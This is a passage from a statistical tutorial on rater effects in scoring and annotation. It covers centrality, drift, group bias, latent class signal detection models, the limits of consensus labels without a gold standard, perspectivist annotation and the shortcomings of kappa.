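| Standard deviation of raw scores | −0.93 | −0.95 | −0.96 |

As the criteria grew further apart in difficulty, the most central rater's average infit rose from 0.90 to 1.45, so centrality went from producing low infit to producing high infit. This happens because a central rater gives middling scores on both easy and hard criteria, and the model expects those scores to differ more as the gap in difficulty widens.

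The plain standard deviation of a rater's scores did almost as well as the two best signs and needs no model, but it works only if raters receive similar mixes of work, as they did here. The weakness of the residual–expected correlation is that it is also negative for a rater who guesses. Checking the raw scores helps, because a guesser who uses the whole scale has a wide spread.

In scores from 31 raters on a German speaking exam, the spread of a rater's raw scores on three-point tasks correlated 0.76 with the spread of their raw scores on four-point tasks. For infit, the correlation was 0.09. The raters' true centrality is unknown, but a measure of a stable habit should at least give similar results on both types of task.

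Jin and Eckes built their simulation on a many-facet model that measures centrality directly:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = \theta - \beta - \eta - \omega\,\gamma_k$$

As in the ordinary many-facet model, η is the rater's severity. The new parameter, ω, scales the spacing between the rater's thresholds. At ω = 2 the thresholds are twice as far apart as at ω = 1, so the rater uses the middle scores more. When ω is below 1, the rater favours the extremes. The model adds only one parameter per rater, but it assumes that the rater avoids both ends of the scale in the same proportion. HRM-SDT can also describe a rater who avoids only the top scores.

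Jin and Eckes report that in one of their earlier studies, correcting for centrality moved examinees an average of about five places in the ranking on a writing test and three on a speaking test. They also cite evidence that centrality is hard to reduce through rater training.

### Neighbouring grades that a rater confuses

HRM-SDT still assumes that a rater separates every pair of adjacent grades equally well. A teacher might easily distinguish a 1 from a 2 and a 3 from a 4, but find a 2 and a 3 almost alike. If the distances between the impressions are 2.5, 0.6 and 2.5, with each cut halfway, the teacher gives a 3 or more to 38% of the essays that deserve a 2, and a 2 or less to 38% of those that deserve a 3. Only 11% of the essays that deserve a 1 get a higher score.

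The pattern to look for is frequent confusion in both directions at one boundary and little elsewhere. Moving a criterion can't produce this pattern, because raising the cut between 2 and 3 means the rater gives fewer true 2s a 3 but more true 3s a 2.

DeCarlo and Zhou (2020), in *A Latent Class Signal Detection Model for Rater Scoring*, drop the equal-distance assumption by giving each grade its own position on the rater's line of impressions, with the order of the grades fixed. On a four-point scale, this raises the number of parameters per rater from four to six. They also provide tests and plots for checking whether the distances differ, and illustrate them on a large language test.

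The extra flexibility of unequal distances may not be worthwhile. Zhou fitted each model to data simulated from the other. The equal-distance model still revealed all the raters' habits in data simulated with unequal distances, though it distorted them somewhat when only two raters scored each essay. On real essay scores from a large language test, information criteria such as the BIC favoured equal distances. An analyst can therefore start with HRM-SDT and try unequal distances only if one boundary causes most of the disagreements.

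### Harshness towards one group

A rater may be fair on average but strict with one group, which researchers call *differential rater functioning*. If the dataset records the group, the analyst can add a term to the many-facet model for each combination of rater and group. The evidence for this bias is a gap between groups that is larger for one rater than for colleagues who scored the same people. A gap in one rater's scores alone isn't enough, because the groups may differ in quality.

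In an earlier study, Eckes looked for such a gap between male and female candidates on the German test. The raters differed strongly in overall severity but, as a group, showed no gender bias. Individual raters could still be biased, since opposite biases cancel out in an average.

Sometimes nobody knows which grouping of raters matters. In *Rater Model Using Signal Detection Theory for Latent Differential Rater Functioning*, Park and Xing (2019) extended the latent class signal detection model to infer the subgroups from the raters' scoring. They recovered the model's parameters adequately in simulations that varied sample size and rater precision, and also found the model effective on real data.

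The model does not label the groups it infers. They might correspond to gender or first language, but also to handwriting or an unusual essay topic. Some may not be groups of people, because the model could use an extra group to absorb errors that the raters share. The analyst needs more information about the essays before concluding that any rater is biased.

### Drift from one session to the next

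Park studied *rater drift*, the change in raters' behaviour over time, on a teacher certification test scored from 1 to 6. The analysis covered 32 raters who had worked on at least six of seven administrations, each with between 3,326 and 10,659 candidates. Park fitted the latent class signal detection model separately to each administration, rescaled every rater's cuts so that the lowest class sits at 0 and the highest at 1, and plotted them over time.

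Most raters' cuts stayed close to the neutral positions. Rater 3 was an exception, with a strict cut for a 6 and a lenient one for a 2, and gave no 1s in six of the administrations, a pattern of lasting centrality rather than drift. Averaged over all raters, no cut moved by more than about 0.015 score points per administration, but this average can hide drift if some raters become stricter while others become more lenient.

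Average detection varied more, from 3.0 to 4.0. With neutral cuts and the logistic curve, this means an essay in the middle of the scale would get exactly the right score 64% to 76% of the time.

Park then simulated ten raters and 1,080 essays to find out which kind of drift affects classification more. Moving most raters' cuts barely changed how many essays the model classified correctly. Raising the raters' average detection from 2 to 4 had a greater effect. The cuts moved by only a sixth to a half of a score point, and the model re-estimated every rater's cuts each time, so it could correct for the shifts. It can't recover information lost to noise. A programme that adds up raw scores would not correct for severity drift.

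A shift shared by all the raters is much harder to detect. If quality is continuous, scores fall in much the same way whether the raters have become stricter or the candidates are weaker. Testing programmes therefore mix in old answers and have the raters score them again.

Rescoring old answers and comparing the pass rates can make raters seem stricter when they haven't changed. Suppose 80% of the answers should fail, and every rater is right 90% of the time. A programme picks 100 answers that passed last year and 100 that failed, and the raters score them again with the same accuracy. On average, about 78 of the 200 now pass, down from 100, because nearly a third of last year's passes were mistakes, and most of those now fail.

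Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, correct for this by grouping answers by the score the first rater gave them last year. For each group, they compare the scores a second rater gave such answers last year with the scores they get now. In the example, a second rater last year would have passed only 65% of the answers that the first rater passed, so 65% this year is no sign of drift. They then combine the results across groups.

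In simulations with 50 to 1,000 rescored answers, only this conditional comparison worked. Its false alarm rate was somewhat below the nominal rate, and it had good power to detect real drift. Treating the scores as ranks instead of numbers made little difference. The method needs second ratings from the original session, so a programme has to plan for it.

### Changes within a session

A rater may also change between the first essay of the day and the last, or judge an essay against the one before it. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* adds both effects. In simplified form, for the t-th person a rater scores:

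$$\ln\frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = s_t\,(\theta_t - \beta - \gamma_k - \eta_t), \qquad \text{average of } \eta_t = \rho\,\theta_{t-1}$$

The factor s_t measures how sharply raters distinguish good from poor work at position t, and it can rise with practice or fall with fatigue. The *anchoring effect*, ρ, describes how the quality of the previous person's work affects a rater's severity. A rater with a positive ρ tends to be harsher after seeing good work.

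The main test used odour ratings from 100 people chosen at random from a larger study, in which each participant rated ten of 58 odours. The analysis combined ratings of how pleasant, warm, familiar and edible each odour seemed, on five-point scales. The larger study varied the order in which odours were presented, so an effect of position is unlikely to come from the odours themselves.

Raters became better at telling odours apart as they went along. The practice factor rose from about 0.86 for the first odour to about 1.10 around the eighth or ninth, then fell to 1.05. The evidence for anchoring was weak. Some raters had estimates of ρ above 1 in absolute value, but even their 95% intervals included zero, which is not surprising with only nine transitions per rater.

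The researchers compared the models on WAIC, an estimate of how well a model would predict new data, for which lower is better.

| Model | WAIC |
|---|---|
| Generalised many-facet model | 11,159 |
| With added terms for how each rater judges each odour and how each odour does on each question | 9,660 |
| With practice and anchoring as well | 9,646 |

The added terms that don't depend on order account for about 1,500 points of the improvement, while the dynamic part adds only 14, so ignoring order would have made little difference on these data. The data are also a poor guide to fatigue in a professional who marks essays all day, because they come from untrained people rating ten odours.

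The model uses the same practice curve for every rater, so it can't identify a rater who tires early. Estimating a separate curve for each rater would take many more questions and subjects, according to the researchers' preliminary simulations. Fitting the full model took about 43 minutes, compared with 25 minutes for the simplest model.

### Fitting the models

The function rm.sdt in the R package sirt fits HRM-SDT. Its manual page, *Hierarchical Rater Model Based on Signal Detection Theory (HRM-SDT)*, lists options for sharing d and the criteria across all raters or estimating them separately for each rater, each question or each rater-question combination. An analyst can fit several versions and compare them by information criteria.

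By default, the function doesn't estimate rater parameters. The default minimum for d is 0.5, so a spammer with d = 0 will look slightly better than a guesser. Scores on the page start at 0, which puts the neutral cuts at 0.5, 1.5 and so on.

Models with more parameters need more data, especially at the ends of the scale. Park describes a simulation by Boughton, Klinger and Gierl in which the outermost thresholds were poorly estimated because few essays got extreme scores. If a rater has given only three 4s, the estimate of that rater's top threshold is very uncertain.

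| Symptom | Model | Extra data needed | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores too low or too high by a similar amount everywhere | Original hierarchical rater model | None beyond linked double ratings | immer (R) |
| Avoids both ends of the scale | HRM-SDT, or a many-facet model with a centrality parameter | Shared answers at both ends of the scale | sirt (R) for HRM-SDT; a general Bayesian package such as NIMBLE for the other |
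| Never uses a score, or is strict only at the top | HRM-SDT | Shared answers that deserve the scores in question | sirt (R) |
| Confuses two neighbouring grades | Ordered perceptual distributions | Many shared answers from both grades, ideally with more than two ratings each | Latent class software or NIMBLE |
| Harsh to a known group | Many-facet model with a rater-by-group term | Group membership, and people from each group for every rater | Facets or TAM (R) |
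| Harsh to an unknown group | Latent subgroup model | A large dataset, and background information to interpret the groups | Latent class software |
| Individual raters change between sessions | Latent class signal detection model, fitted to each session | Dates, and the same raters in several sessions | Latent GOLD |
| The whole team changes between sessions | Conditional comparison of rescored answers | Old answers scored again, and second ratings from the original session | Any statistics package |
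| Changes with practice, or is swayed by the previous item | Dynamic many-facet model | The order in which each rater worked | NIMBLE |

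## Checking that the estimated label is the true label

Every model so far infers the true label from the raters' own answers. The estimated label is a weighted consensus in which consistent raters count for more, and each rater's bias, variability or detection is measured relative to that consensus. If the consensus is wrong, these estimates are wrong too, even when the model fits the data perfectly.

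### A bias that every rater shares

The hierarchical rater model calculates the probability of a score k from the distance k − ξ − φ, where ξ is the ideal rating and φ the rater's bias. Suppose we add one point to every rater's bias and take one point off every ideal rating. The distance stays the same:

$$k-(\xi-1)-(\varphi+1)=k-\xi-\varphi$$

All the scores are therefore exactly as likely as before. The part of the model that links ability to the ideal rating can also adjust by moving each question's step difficulties down one place, so that deserving a 2 is now as hard as deserving a 3 was. The students' abilities need not change.

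Suppose fair raters with a variability of 0.43 score essays from 1 to 6, and half the essays deserve a 3 and half a 4. The essays that deserve a 3 get a 3 about 88% of the time. If those essays really deserved a 2 and the others a 3, and every rater were lenient by one point, the scores would follow the same probabilities. More essays or more raters from the same pool would not distinguish the two cases.

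The equivalence fails only if some essays already have the lowest possible ideal rating. The ends of the scale therefore carry some information about a shared bias, but that information depends on how the model treats scores that would fall off the scale, which is the part of the model Linacre criticises. If few essays lie near the ends, the overall level of the biases comes mostly from the analyst's starting assumptions, which usually centre the biases on zero. The four Turkish teachers' scores are therefore good evidence of how much the teachers differed, but not of whether they were lenient as a group.

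With yes-or-no labels, the model can sometimes detect that all the raters are strict when they miss different positive items, because some items then get only a single yes. But if they all miss the same items, those items get no yeses and the model classifies them as negative. Shared errors can also go the other way. Many of the workers who looked for ducks in photographs also counted grebes, and a two-class model fitted to their answers alone could not identify this as an error.

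### Two raters who make the same mistake

Half the items are positive, and raters A, C and D each label 80% of the positives and 80% of the negatives correctly. D's errors are independent of the others'. A and C trained together, and they are both wrong on the same 10% of items, instead of the 4% we would expect if their errors were independent.

A and C agree on 80% of the items, because they are both right on 70% and both wrong on 10%. Each of them agrees with D on 68%. If all errors were independent, the agreement g between two raters with accuracies a and b would satisfy

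$$2g-1=(2a-1)(2b-1)$$

For the three pairs, the left-hand side is 0.60, 0.36 and 0.36. Solving the three equations gives these estimates:

| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy | True d′ | Estimated d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 80% | 89% | 1.68 | 2.42 |
| Rater C | 80% | 89% | 1.68 | 2.42 |
| Rater D | 80% | 73% | 1.68 | 1.24 |

The two raters who share mistakes look accurate, and the independent rater looks poor. The model reproduces the frequencies of all eight answer patterns exactly, so no test of fit could reveal the error. Walter and Irwig noted that the same thing may have happened to Reader 2 of the chest X-rays.

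The model also misestimates the labels. When A and C say yes and D says no, it gives the item a 96% chance of being positive, but the real chance is 64%. A manager who trusted the estimates might dismiss D, the only rater whose errors were independent of the others'.

In *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, Pepe and Janes (2007) derived general formulas that convert the associations between the results of three tests into estimates of accuracy. They conclude that the estimators "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails.

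### Comparisons with a gold standard

Medical researchers have debated this problem for decades, because they often have several imperfect tests for a disease and no *gold standard*, a test accurate enough to treat as the truth. In a few cases they do have one and can compare it with a latent class model's estimates. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) discusses several such comparisons, including one that uses Pepe and Janes's data on three hearing tests given to 666 people.

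| | False alarm rate, latent class model | False alarm rate, gold standard | Miss rate, latent class model | Miss rate, gold standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 12.9% | 40.1% | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Test 2 | 13.3% | 36.0% | 23.8% | 37.5% |
| Test 3 | 31.2% | 53.7% | 10.2% | 24.9% |

All six estimated error rates are too low. John Uebersax explained why in 1988. The model puts some people with normal hearing in its "normal" class and others in its "impaired" class. Test 1 is positive for 12.9% of the first group and 84.1% of the second. Its true false alarm rate is a weighted average of the two, so it can't be below 12.9%. If 38% of the people with normal hearing were in the wrong class, the average would be 0.62 × 12.9% + 0.38 × 84.1%, or about 40%, which matches the gold standard. The same 38% gives false alarm rates of about 37% for Test 2 and 53% for Test 3, close to the gold standard's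 36.0% and 53.7%. This suggests that the tests do measure one thing in common, but that it only partly overlaps with hearing impairment.

A survey of 954 University of Maryland graduates gives a similar result. They answered three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a D or an F (the third asked for their worst grade), and researchers checked the answers against the registrar's records. For the first question, the model estimated a miss rate of 2.1%, but the rate based on the records was 26.2%. For the third, the figures were 1.2% and 25.0%. We would see these gaps if about a quarter of the people with a bad grade denied or forgot it however the question was worded. Because their answers were consistent, the model would then classify them as having no bad grades and count no error.

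Uebersax's result requires each rater to distinguish the latent classes at least as well as guessing, and the ratings to be independent of an item's true label given its latent class. Rater D breaks the second condition. The latent class in that example has shifted towards whatever A and C have in common, while D still responds to the true label, so D's estimated error rate is too high. Spencer also constructs an example in which a background variable determines every answer and the model greatly overstates the false alarm rate. Estimated error rates are often too low, but an analyst can't assume that they always are.

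A more elaborate model doesn't settle whether the estimated label is the true label. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) examines models that allow tests to share errors. According to a National Institutes of Health summary of the work, the estimates depended on how the analyst assumed the errors were shared, and it was nearly impossible to tell from the data which assumption was right.

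### In defence of the estimates

Defenders of latent class models usually compare them with the realistic alternative, treating one imperfect test as the truth. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated 500 people who took five tests. Four of the tests shared errors among infected people, and the fifth was independent of the other four.

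An analysis that treated the fifth test as perfect underestimated the other tests' specificity (the share of uninfected people who test negative) by 10% to 20%, and its 95% intervals never contained the true value. For the latent class model that wrongly assumed independence, about 95% of the intervals for the other tests' specificity contained the true value. But this model underestimated the specificity of the independent fifth test, which is the same problem as Rater D's, and only 8.3% of those intervals contained the true value.

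Keddie and colleagues conclude that wrongly assuming errors are independent is still much better than wrongly treating a test as a gold standard. They also recommend routinely allowing for shared errors among infected people, which reduced efficiency by at most 2% when the errors were in fact independent.

They then reanalysed five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, in 320 patients in Thailand. Doctors had often treated a laboratory culture as the gold standard, which assumes that it misses nobody. Six latent class models gave estimates of between 60% and 74% for the share of infected patients that culture detects, depending on how they allowed for errors shared between tests. The exact figure is uncertain, but culture misses at least a quarter of infections under all six models. A conclusion about an error this large can hold even when the right model is in doubt, but a ranking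 of three similar raters may not.

The dispute continues, as the title of Albert (2021), *Continued controversy in using latent class models for estimating diagnostic accuracy*, indicates. Poor reporting is partly to blame. A systematic review, *Latent Class Models in Diagnostic Studies When There is No Reference Standard* (2014), found that published studies often report too little about model fit and outside evidence for readers to judge their conclusions. An annotation project can avoid this problem by running the checks below and publishing the results.

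### Check 1: agreement between pairs of raters

The first check needs only the ratings already collected. For each pair of raters, it subtracts the rate of agreement predicted by the fitted model from the rate observed. The difference is called a *residual*, and a large one means that the model does not fit how the pair answers. Three raters with yes-or-no labels always give residuals of zero or close to it, because the model's seven unknowns can usually reproduce the seven free proportions in the data, so this check needs at least four raters.

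The pair with the largest residual is usually not the pair that shares errors. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated four tests, of which Tests 1 and 2 shared errors among diseased people. They tried 504 combinations of accuracy, sample size and other settings, with 1,000 datasets for each. The residuals flagged Tests 1 and 2 in 12.1% of the datasets and Tests 3 and 4, which did not share errors, in 64.9%.

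One of their settings shows how this happens. Each test was right 90% of the time. Tests 1 and 2 agreed on 87% of people, and every other pair agreed on 82%. To fit the high agreement between Tests 1 and 2, the model overestimated their accuracy and predicted 86% agreement for that pair. To keep its predictions at 82% for pairs combining Test 1 or 2 with Test 3 or 4, it had to underestimate the accuracy of Tests 3 and 4. It then predicted only 79% agreement between Tests 3 and 4, so the misfit appeared in that pair.

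The residuals worked as intended mainly when Tests 3 and 4 were much more accurate than Tests 1 and 2. They were somewhat better at showing that there was a problem somewhere, since at least one pair stood out in 74.3% of the datasets. Missing the problem matters because, across all the settings, the 95% intervals for the hit rates of Tests 1 and 2 contained the true values only about 18% of the time.

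Analysts can better identify which raters share errors by looking at how they work, for instance who trained together, who sits together, or which automated raters use the same language model. They can then add a term to the model for the extra agreement between each suspected pair. *Latent Class Log-Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) found that including the right pairs reduced bias substantially but didn't always remove it. In simulations with 2,000 patients and shared errors modelled on childhood tuberculosis tests, even the correct model overestimated one hit rate by about 7 percentage points on average.

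They also tried including every pair, with priors that pull small terms towards zero. When only diseased people's results shared errors, this worked about as well as knowing the right pairs. When healthy people's results did too, only 78% of the fits converged, and the bias was larger than with the right pairs but smaller than with a model that left out shared errors.

Another sign of shared errors is more unanimous items than independent errors would produce. In the melioidosis data, 69 patients tested positive on all five tests. The model that assumed independence predicted 49, and the one that allowed shared errors in both groups predicted 65.

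Asking the same automated rater to label an item repeatedly is an extreme case of shared errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that conditional independence failed between repeated judgements of the same items for every language model it tested. It corrects for this by adding a parameter for the correlation between repeated ratings. Estimating that parameter without any known labels takes at least four ratings per item, and even with four, two solutions can fit equally well.

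### Check 2: items with known labels

Items with known labels provide a direct check, because their labels don't come from the raters under test. According to the National Institutes of Health summary, Albert and Dodd's follow-up study found that knowing the truth for even a small percentage of cases also made the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence between raters' errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* proves that, in its model, two ratings per item are enough when some items are labelled. The labelled items also make it possible to identify a rater who is systematically wrong, which the model can't do without them.

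A random sample is best for estimating error rates, but sampling items where the raters disagree and the model still gives one label a high probability tests the estimated labels more efficiently. In the example with Raters A, C and D, A and C outvote D on 22% of the items, and the model gives its labels on those items about a 96% chance of being correct. Their actual accuracy is 64%. If an expert labeled 30 of these items, about 19 would match the model's labels instead of the predicted 29, a gap large enough to reveal the problem without further statistics.

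Known items can also give useful limits when the analyst is unwilling to assume anything about shared errors. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) treats the case where raters' errors can depend on each other in any way at all, and shows that the data then determine only a range for each quantity. If a rater says yes to a share r of the items, with hit rate h and false alarm rate f, the share of positives is

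$$p=\frac{r-f}{h-f}$$

Suppose a rater like B says yes to 28% of the items, and items with known labels show that the hit rate h is between 50% and 70% and the false-alarm rate f is between 2% and 8%. Then p, the share of items whose true label is yes, is between 32% and 54%. This range is wide, but it doesn't depend on how the raters' errors are related.

Known labels can be wrong, because the experts who set them also make mistakes, including when they judge AI outputs. An expert from outside the project is less likely than the person who trained the raters to share their blind spots.

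### Check 3: detection across sessions and partners

A rater's estimated detection should stay roughly the same from one session to the next if the items are similar. A sudden change suggests that the rater, the items or the model's assumptions have changed.

Stability is weak evidence that the labels are true, because a shared blind spot can also be stable. Changing the rater's partners is more informative. In the invented example, A looks 89% accurate next to C and D. If an equally accurate independent rater replaces C, A's estimate falls to 80%, although A hasn't changed. With four or more raters per item, the analyst can simulate this by leaving out one rater at a time and refitting. If A's estimated detection drops when C is left out and rises again when C is put back, the two probably share errors.

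### Check 4: instructions that should move only the criterion

Under a signal detection model, telling raters "if in doubt, say harmful" should lower their criterion without changing their detection. A project can test this by giving the same raters two similar batches of items, one with this instruction and one with the opposite, and fitting the model to each batch.

If d′ changes as well, one of the assumptions is wrong. Suppose a rater's impressions have a standard deviation of 1.5 for positive items and 1 for negative items. The rater has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20% under normal instructions, and each special instruction moves the cut-off by half a unit.

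| Instruction | False alarm rate | Hit rate | Calculated d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say yes if in doubt | 37% | 88% | 1.52 |
| Normal | 20% | 80% | 1.68 |
| Say no if in doubt | 9% | 69% | 1.85 |

The rater's impressions are the same in all three rows, but d′ appears to improve as the rater becomes stricter. Comparing a strict rater with a lenient one by d′ would produce the same error. A model that estimates the two spreads separately can correct this error if the raters give ordered scores.

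The estimated share of positive items should also stay the same, because instructions to raters can't change the items. If it rises when the raters become more lenient, the latent class depends on the raters' threshold. This can happen when quality varies continuously and the two classes are only a simplification. The experiment can't detect an error that all the raters share, though, since raters who all mistake grebes for ducks can be strict or lenient about grebes too.

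### Check 5: expert scores inside the model

Many testing programmes have an expert score some of the essays that ordinary raters also score. The latent class signal detection model can include the expert as another rater, with their own detection parameter and criteria. This shows whether the expert is better than the other raters at telling the grades apart, but the consensus still defines the grades.

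Alternatively, the expert's scores can limit which classes the model may assign. If the expert gives an essay a 3, the model may assign it only to class 2, 3 or 4, in case the expert is a point off. The analyst fits the model with and without the limit and compares each rater's d. If a rater's d is low in both fits, the rater is noisy. If d is high without the limit but drops sharply with it, the rater agrees with colleagues about something the expert doesn't reward, such as length or neat handwriting.

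We can't tell from fit statistics which version is closer to the truth. The limited model can never fit the ordinary raters' scores better than the other version, because it is more constrained, so a worse fit is not evidence against the expert.

### When there may be no single true label

All five checks assume that there is a true label, but people sometimes disagree about what it is. Spencer's example is a defendant who committed a crime but against whom the evidence is too weak. The correct verdict is guilty if we care about the facts, but not guilty if we care about legal proof. Spencer's earlier latent class analysis of 271 American criminal trials estimated that juries convicted 25% of the defendants who should have been acquitted, and that judges would have convicted 37%. Spencer argues that the jury figure is probably too low under either definition, while the judges' figure could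 be too high. The sample was not random, so neither rate applies to trials in general.

The same question arises when raters label offensive comments. One view is that the rubric defines the true label. If the guidelines say that a comment is offensive when it insults a person for belonging to a group, a rater who labels an angry comment about tax policy as offensive has made an error. On this view, raters should act as Linacre's scoring machines, and disagreement calls for clearer guidelines or more training. This suits a platform that has to apply one published rule to everyone.

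The other view, called *perspectivism*, is that disagreement over such labels is often informative. People's backgrounds and experiences affect what they find hateful, and a majority vote can discard the judgement of the group that a comment targets. Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026) take this view in *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*. They had ten annotators each label the same 3,000 Italian social media comments about immigration as racist or not, with minimal training and no adjudication.

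One annotator labelled 379 comments as racist and another labelled 1,575. The annotators unanimously labelled only 5.2% of comments as racist and 23.8% as not racist. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was 0.389, far below the 0.667 that researchers usually want as a minimum.

Their model gives each comment a severity θ and each annotator a detection parameter λ and a threshold γ:

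$$P(\text{racist})=\Phi(\lambda\,\theta-\gamma)$$

Here Φ is the area under the standard normal curve, so this is a signal detection model under another name. The model newly allows a comment to have several severities, one for each group of like-minded annotators, and infers from the ratings how many groups there are and who belongs to which. It found two groups, with six and four members. Their severities had a correlation of 0.60, so the groups ranked most comments similarly but differed on some, which tended to contain political terms and opinions about the news.

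Grouping doesn't account for all the disagreement, since members of the same group also had very different thresholds for calling a comment racist. Annotator 1 had a 50% chance of saying "racist" when a comment was about 1.4 standard deviations more severe than average (2.03/1.47). Annotator 9, in the same group, had a 50% chance at average severity. A perspectivist could attribute this difference to values and a rubric writer to a missing definition, and the model fits both explanations equally well.

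The evidence for two groups is also limited. Cucco and colleagues compared versions in which the two severities were correlated or uncorrelated, and the correlated version predicted the ratings much better. They don't report results for a version with a single severity. The model also assumes that every answer is a genuine judgement, so careless annotators could distort the groups. Because the annotators had almost no training, we can't tell from the study how much of the disagreement a detailed rubric would have removed.

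A project can collect some of the missing evidence by having the same people relabel some comments a few weeks later. Noise should change between the two rounds, while real differences in perspective should mostly remain. If the project then clarifies the rubric and the gap between the groups closes, the original disagreement was largely about the wording. If a stable gap remains, a single label hides that difference, and the project can publish a label for each group or say whose judgement the label represents.

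The choice of annotators matters as much as the choice of model. Cucco and colleagues note that their ten annotators had similar social backgrounds. If nobody on a panel holds a particular view, the ratings will not reflect it, so a project studying how immigrants would judge comments about immigration has to recruit immigrants as annotators.

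## Deciding what to do about a biased or a noisy rater

Two neurologists each graded the same 149 patients on a four-point scale, from certain multiple sclerosis down to little or no sign of it. They gave the same grade to only 64 patients, or 43%. The data became well known through Landis and Koch (1977), in *The measurement of observer agreement for categorical data*, which uses them to illustrate measures of agreement between raters. The best known of these measures is kappa:

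$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

p_o is the share of items on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share we would expect if each rater assigned grades at random, at their usual rates. The neurologists agreed on 43% of items, and chance alone would produce 28% agreement, so kappa is (0.43 − 0.28)/(1 − 0.28) = 0.21. From kappa alone, a clinic might conclude that the two neurologists could hardly recognise the disease.

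DeCarlo fitted the latent class signal detection model to the same grades and reached a different conclusion. Both neurologists had a d of about 4.02, equivalent to a d′ of about 2.2, which is better than the 1.68 of the invented Rater A, but their criteria differed. One gave the top grade to 84 patients and the other to 44, and in 70 of the 85 cases where they disagreed, the same neurologist gave the more definite diagnosis. Under the model, their grades together put an estimated 94% of the patients in the right class.

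DeCarlo warned that the sample was small and that the 94% is probably too high. The model calculates this figure from its own probabilities, as if its estimates of the raters were exact. "Right" here means the right latent class, since nobody confirmed the diagnoses. Even so, the disagreements were lopsided, which suggests that the neurologists mainly needed to agree on what counts as a "certain" case.

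### Equal detection, unequal kappas

Raters A and B, who differ only in their criteria, show how much kappa depends on things other than detection.

| Pair of raters | Kappa, half the items positive | Kappa, one item in ten positive |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters like A | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Two raters like B | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| A with B | 0.28 | 0.16 |

The neutral pair has the highest kappa on a balanced set, but the strict pair has the highest when positives are rare, although no rater's ability to tell positives from negatives has changed. Uebersax (1987), in *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement*, gives the same two figures for raters like A and warns that researchers who follow the conventional guidelines for kappa could discard a useful procedure.

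Kappa also depends on how difficulty varies between items. Suppose raters label 80% of a balanced set correctly. If every item is equally hard, kappa is 0.36. If 60% of the items are obvious and the raters guess at random on the rest, their accuracy is still 80%, but kappa is 0.60. Uebersax's paper compares these two kinds of decision-making and concludes that we can't infer the quality of the raters from kappa, because many combinations of rater skill and item difficulty can produce the same value.

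Kappa can still show whether raters agree more often than chance would predict, and a low value is a good reason to investigate.

### When a strict rater does little harm

DeCarlo also calculated that, with three raters, raising one rater's detection made the estimated labels more accurate, while moving that rater's criterion barely changed their accuracy. The invented raters give a similar result when two raters like A and a third rater label a balanced set and the model is given all their parameters.

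| Third rater | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Same as Rater A | 90% |
| Criterion raised to 0.4 | 89% |
| Criterion raised to 0.8, like Rater B | 87% |
| Detection raised from 1.68 to 2.52 | 93% |
| Detection doubled to 3.36 | 95% |

The criterion matters little here because the model allows for it. If all three raters are like B, a yes from any one of them makes an item more likely positive than negative, since B so rarely says yes by mistake. Labelling every such item positive is right 87% of the time. A majority vote by the same three raters is right only 76% of the time, because it requires two yeses. (Both figures assume that the raters make their errors independently.)

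A project that doesn't use a model to produce its final labels gets no such correction. The strict essay marker from the beginning, whose scores averaged about half a point too low, ranks essays as well as a neutral marker with the same detection. But if the pass mark is 3, an essay that deserves a 3 passes 80% of the time with the neutral marker and 52% of the time with the strict one. Averaging raw scores doesn't remove the strict marker's bias.

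Bias also matters more when raters see different items. Yeates, Maluf and colleagues (2023), in *Using video-based examiner score comparison and adjustment (VESCA)*, studied a medical school exam held at two sites, where eight groups of examiners assessed 126 students and no two groups saw the same student. To link the groups, the researchers filmed some students at each of the 16 stations and asked all the examiners for a station to score the same four videos from it. They then used these shared scores in a many-facet Rasch model to separate the examiners' severity from the students' ability.

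A student of the same ability would have scored 82.0% with the most lenient group and 75.1% with the harshest. The raw averages wrongly made a different group look harshest. After adjustment, the median student moved six places in the ranking, and 27% of students moved by at least a tenth of the class. Only one student's pass or fail result changed. Scores averaged 77%, and a shift of a few points affects the result only for students close to the pass mark.

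Examiners completed only 47% of the video scorings, below the 60% to 70% participation at which the group's earlier analysis had found that adjustments stayed much the same. The 27% is therefore a rough indication of how much severity can affect rankings, and a weak basis for changing an individual student's grade.

### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Adding raters is the simplest response to disagreement, but it reduces only some kinds of error. In the hierarchical rater model, a score away from the ends of the scale is roughly the ideal rating ξ plus the rater's bias φ and some noise with spread ψ. If R raters score the same item and their noise is independent, then

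$$\text{average score}\approx\xi+\bar\varphi+\text{noise},\qquad \text{variance of the noise}=\frac{\psi^2}{R}$$

where φ̄ is the raters' mean bias and ψ is the same for all of them. The expected squared error is φ̄² + ψ²/R. More raters shrink the second term and leave the first alone. Here are the figures for raters who all have a bias of −0.5 and a variability of 0.65, with the typical error as the square root of that sum:

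| Raters per item | Mean bias | Spread of the noise | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| 2 | −0.50 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 4 | −0.50 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 16 | −0.50 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| 100 | −0.50 | 0.07 | 0.50 |

Adding a second rater improves the average more than adding a third and fourth combined, and after four raters the remaining error is mostly bias. Averaging helps more when raters' biases differ. If some are harsh and others lenient, their biases partly cancel, and as the panel grows, its mean bias approaches that of the whole pool.

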